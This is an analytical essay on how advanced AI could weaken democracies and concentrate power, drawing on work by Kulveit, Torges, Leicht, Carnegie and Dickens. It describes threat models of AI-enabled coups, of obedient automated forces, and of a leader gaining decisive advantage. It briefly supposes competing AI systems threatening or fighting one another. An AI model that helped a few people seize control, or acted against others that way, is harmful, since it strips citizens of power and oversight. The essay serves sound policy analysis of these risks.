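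Even a low risk of breakdown adds up across a group of countries. Suppose each of the nine democracies on the Astralis list has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking down in any year, and the risks are independent. Each country then has a 95 per cent chance of staying democratic for ten years, but anyone planning around a coalition of all nine faces a 36 per cent chance of losing at least one in that time.

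### Why states need their citizens

AI might also remove some of the reasons governments became democratic. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people influence the state both deliberately, for example by voting, and simply because the state can't function without their work. The second influence is easy to overlook because no modern state has been without it.

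Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, so a government that impoverishes its workers also reduces its own tax revenue. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax the profits of AI companies instead, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it would then have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented. This could happen without anyone seizing power, because companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors. They could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed the process.

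Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike would threaten most of its income. If those taxes provided only 5%, the same strike would threaten little of that income, and the government could ignore the strikers' demands unless it feared losing an election.

Von Knebel's review of research on democracy, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gives this argument a history. He asks why rulers agreed to share power, and finds three main reasons:

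- Economic growth reduced inequality and made wealth easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters who wanted higher taxes.
- Rulers needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and they offered the vote in return. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars.
- Industry needed educated workers, who had more bargaining power than the labourers before them.

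Von Knebel thinks it less likely that rulers gave way mainly because they feared armed citizens, since heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic.

He then describes five ways advanced AI could favour autocrats. It could reduce the need for soldiers and educated workers, and help rulers process information, which autocracies have usually done badly. It could also give an advantage to whoever is least scrupulous about using it, protect rulers against coups, and increase inequality. He thinks the automation of work and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy, and that automated armies and easier repression matter less.

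The Gulf monarchies are some evidence for this view. They get much of their revenue from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and they have become rich without becoming democratic. Norway is evidence against it, because it was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. A new source of revenue may therefore be less dangerous where voters already control the government.

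The argument has other weaknesses. Von Knebel reviewed other people's research and did not test his predictions. He focused on cases where rulers chose to share power, which makes their self-interest look more important than it would in a history of revolutions. The current decline in democracy can't be evidence for the argument, because it began about 25 years ago, long before AI could replace many workers.

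If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the change would also weaken citizens of autocracies, since leaders such as China's depend on their people's labour and taxes too. Regime type might then matter more than it does now, because a vote would be one of the few protections left. But the vote would protect people only while those who controlled the AI respected the result. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people would keep their liberties after superintelligence only if its controllers allowed it.

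### The risk that a few people take control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of humanity's future. He counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-term direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

The estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It leaves out the futures that worry Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose power gradually without anyone seizing it.

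Torges considers the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the leading AI companies, acting alone or together. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- **An autocracy overtakes the democracies.** It might steal American models, sabotage its rivals, adopt AI faster or build industry on a scale they couldn't match. Torges gives this a 2 to 10 per cent chance. He thinks it is more likely if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because autocracies would have more time to benefit from high savings and fewer regulatory barriers.
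- **An elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company.** Torges puts the routes involving only a company leader at about 8 per cent in total, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. That obstacle disappears if the head of government is the company's partner.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how such an alliance could work. Officials or executives could demand exclusive access to the newest AI on security grounds. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power, while everyone else still had older systems.

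Torges says his figures rest on judgement. He set a range for each route using gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, then added up the midpoints of the ranges. Almost every route also depends on a separate guess of about 70 per cent for the chance that a country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The table shows roughly how the total changes with different assumptions. The last three rows simply rescale his figure, without adjusting for the fact that one route, a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, depends less on the 70 per cent guess.

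| Assumption | Chance that fewer than 25 people take control |
|---|---|
| Torges's estimate | 23% |
| With less likely routes added | Up to about 25% |
| A 35% chance of a decisive advantage instead of 70% | About 12% |
| A 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers | About 12% |
| Both of the last two changes | About 6% |

The estimates for each route are more useful than the total. The middle of the range for an autocracy overtaking the democracies is 6 per cent, about a quarter of the total. Keeping democracies ahead would reduce that risk but not the risk from an elected leader, which it could even increase. A president who brings the leading AI companies under close government control to beat China would also have the tools for a takeover at home.

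Torges thinks a takeover is less likely to start in a middle power, so none of his main routes begins in one. Even a perfectly stable democracy in Canada or Japan would therefore do little to reduce the risk unless it could influence events in the United States and China.

### What middle powers can make others do

Leicht doubts that they can. Safety advocates have mostly treated middle powers as a way to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. One approach is to pass laws that companies must obey to sell in a large market, as the EU has done. Other approaches are to seek a treaty or to ask governments to press Washington directly.

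Leicht thinks the first method works best when few people are paying attention. Officials can then quietly agree on technical rules, and companies get used to following them before politicians object. This may explain the success of the EU's data protection law. But AI is now too important for that. If a European rule became costly, an American developer could ask its own government to retaliate. Leicht expects the EU to back down, and he doubts its law adds much to what California already requires. He sees even less hope in the United Nations, which can't constrain a great power that refuses to comply.

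Middle powers would struggle to agree on the strongest measures. Leicht discusses a proposal by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI for middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to stop dangerous AI development. Each country would have a strong incentive to abandon the others and make its own deal with Washington.

He also thinks these attempts do harm, because they let American opponents portray safety rules as a foreign imposition, and because advocates lose influence in their own countries when they ask governments to put a global mission ahead of national interests. He would rather have middle powers defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and protect workers whose wages might otherwise become profits for American companies that only the US government can easily tax. Some of these measures, such as better defences against engineered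 diseases, would also protect people in other countries.

The EU's experience does not yet show whether Leicht is right about enforcement. The Commission faced few consequences for questioning American companies about safety incidents. A fine or a ban that Washington opposed would be a real test of the claim.

Leicht sees one way that middle powers might regain influence over how others build AI, which is to pursue their own interests and become strong. But governments that became strong by putting national interests first would have little practice in acting otherwise.

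### What they would spend leverage on

In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. The government later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) uses this episode to show how much other countries depend on Washington.

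The Carnegie analysis sorts possible futures by how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap or open alternatives. The last column of the table is an inference about how each future would affect a middle power's incentives, and is not part of the analysis.

| Scenario | Progress at the frontier | Gap between the best and cheaper models | Likely effect on a middle power's incentives |
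|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Trades its leverage for access to the best models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Avoids disputes that could cost it a place in a better tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Needs fewer favours, but has to adopt AI quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Has the most freedom to bargain for safety |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that a middle power's best option may be to control something the United States needs, such as part of the chip supply chain, and use it to keep its access to AI. They think such leverage would be valuable in almost every future. Chatham House similarly recommends that countries with existing industrial strengths become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Davidson's essay for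 Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and make sure they receive frontier AI in return.

This advice is sensible for a government that wants to protect its citizens, but it makes middle powers less likely to use their leverage to make AI safer. A country can threaten to withhold a component only so many times. If it uses the threat to get access to a model, it may have no leverage left to demand that someone test the model first. This conflict between getting access and demanding tests is worst in Chokepoint World, where rapid progress leaves the least time for testing.

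Some middle powers already have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government restricted ASML's exports at Washington's urging, but is not known to have made safety tests a condition of supplying anyone.

This kind of bargaining might not make middle powers stronger. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) argues that Leicht's later proposal to combine Europe's industrial expertise with American frontier models would let American companies capture more of Europe's economy. If she is right, European governments would also find it harder to regulate the companies their factories depended on.

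### Good conduct by states with little power

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) describes middle powers as not needing to win a race they were never going to win. This makes their present restraint hard to interpret.

In the earlier example of a race between two countries, a fear of losing control worth 1.5 was too weak to stop a government from rushing. The same fear would stop a middle power whose gain from rushing was only 0.5. If that country acquired a frontier developer and its gain rose to 2, it would rush, even though its fear and form of government had not changed. France moved in this direction between 2022 and 2023, when it went from proposing rules for general-purpose AI to resisting them after Mistral was founded.

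Britain and France are middle powers in AI today, but in the 1950s both still ruled large empires. British forces detained and tortured Kenyans during the Mau Mau uprising, and in 2013 the British government expressed regret and agreed to pay £19.9 million to more than 5,000 survivors. French forces tortured prisoners in the Algerian War. Both countries held competitive elections throughout, but the people they mistreated did not have an equal say in them. Selectorate theory predicts that governments will be indifferent to people who have little say in choosing them, and it would predict similar indifference if a democracy used advanced AI to dominate foreigners.

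Attitudes have changed since then, and holding on to an empire is very different from regulating a technology. The EU also offers more encouraging evidence. AI companies want to sell to its large, rich market, and it used the power this gives it to impose the AI Act's duties on the most capable models. This shows that democracies can use leverage for something other than access or profit, although the duties mostly affect American companies and so don't show what the EU would do if European companies led the field.

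The same doubt applies to autocracies. The United Arab Emirates' conduct in Sudan, where it has had more freedom to act, is a worse sign than anything in its AI policy. Singapore has used its influence more carefully, but it has never had enough to dominate other countries.

### Sturdier democracies, and more of them

The main reply to worries about democratic decline is that democracy looks sturdier in many middle powers than in the United States. France, Canada, Japan and the UK all have higher liberal democracy scores. South Korea's democracy also withstood a severe test in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got past the soldiers and voted within hours to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

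South Korea's escape also shows how AI could weaken a democracy's protection against its own leader. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and citizens gathered outside the assembly to obstruct them. Automated forces that obeyed the president might have used force anyway. A democracy that relies on people's ability to refuse orders could become fragile once its leader no longer needs those people.

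Having several independent states is a second safeguard. In the example of nine democracies, each has about a 5 per cent chance of breaking down within ten years. If the risks are independent, there is a substantial chance that at least one will break down, but a negligible chance that all nine will. AI may make the risks less independent, because if it makes workers and soldiers unnecessary in one country, it will probably do so in the others, and several governments may depend on the same American models.

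The surviving democracies would also need enough power to resist whoever led in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more pessimistic about a race to superintelligence. It argues that if the best AI also makes the fastest improvements to AI, the leader's advantage will keep growing until the leader can defeat everyone else. In that case, nine healthy democracies could not stop a single unhealthy one that was far ahead.

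Dickens outlines a plan to prevent this by sharing each improvement in AI widely before anyone makes the next. Each improvement would have to be small enough that the newest systems couldn't defeat all the older ones combined, so a developer who kept one secret would risk a conflict it couldn't win. He gives the plan about a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working. It would need a binding international agreement and some way to shut down data centres that broke the rules, and many competing AI systems might still threaten or fight one another. He would prefer a treaty that stopped dangerous development altogether, but either agreement would need the consent of the United States and China.
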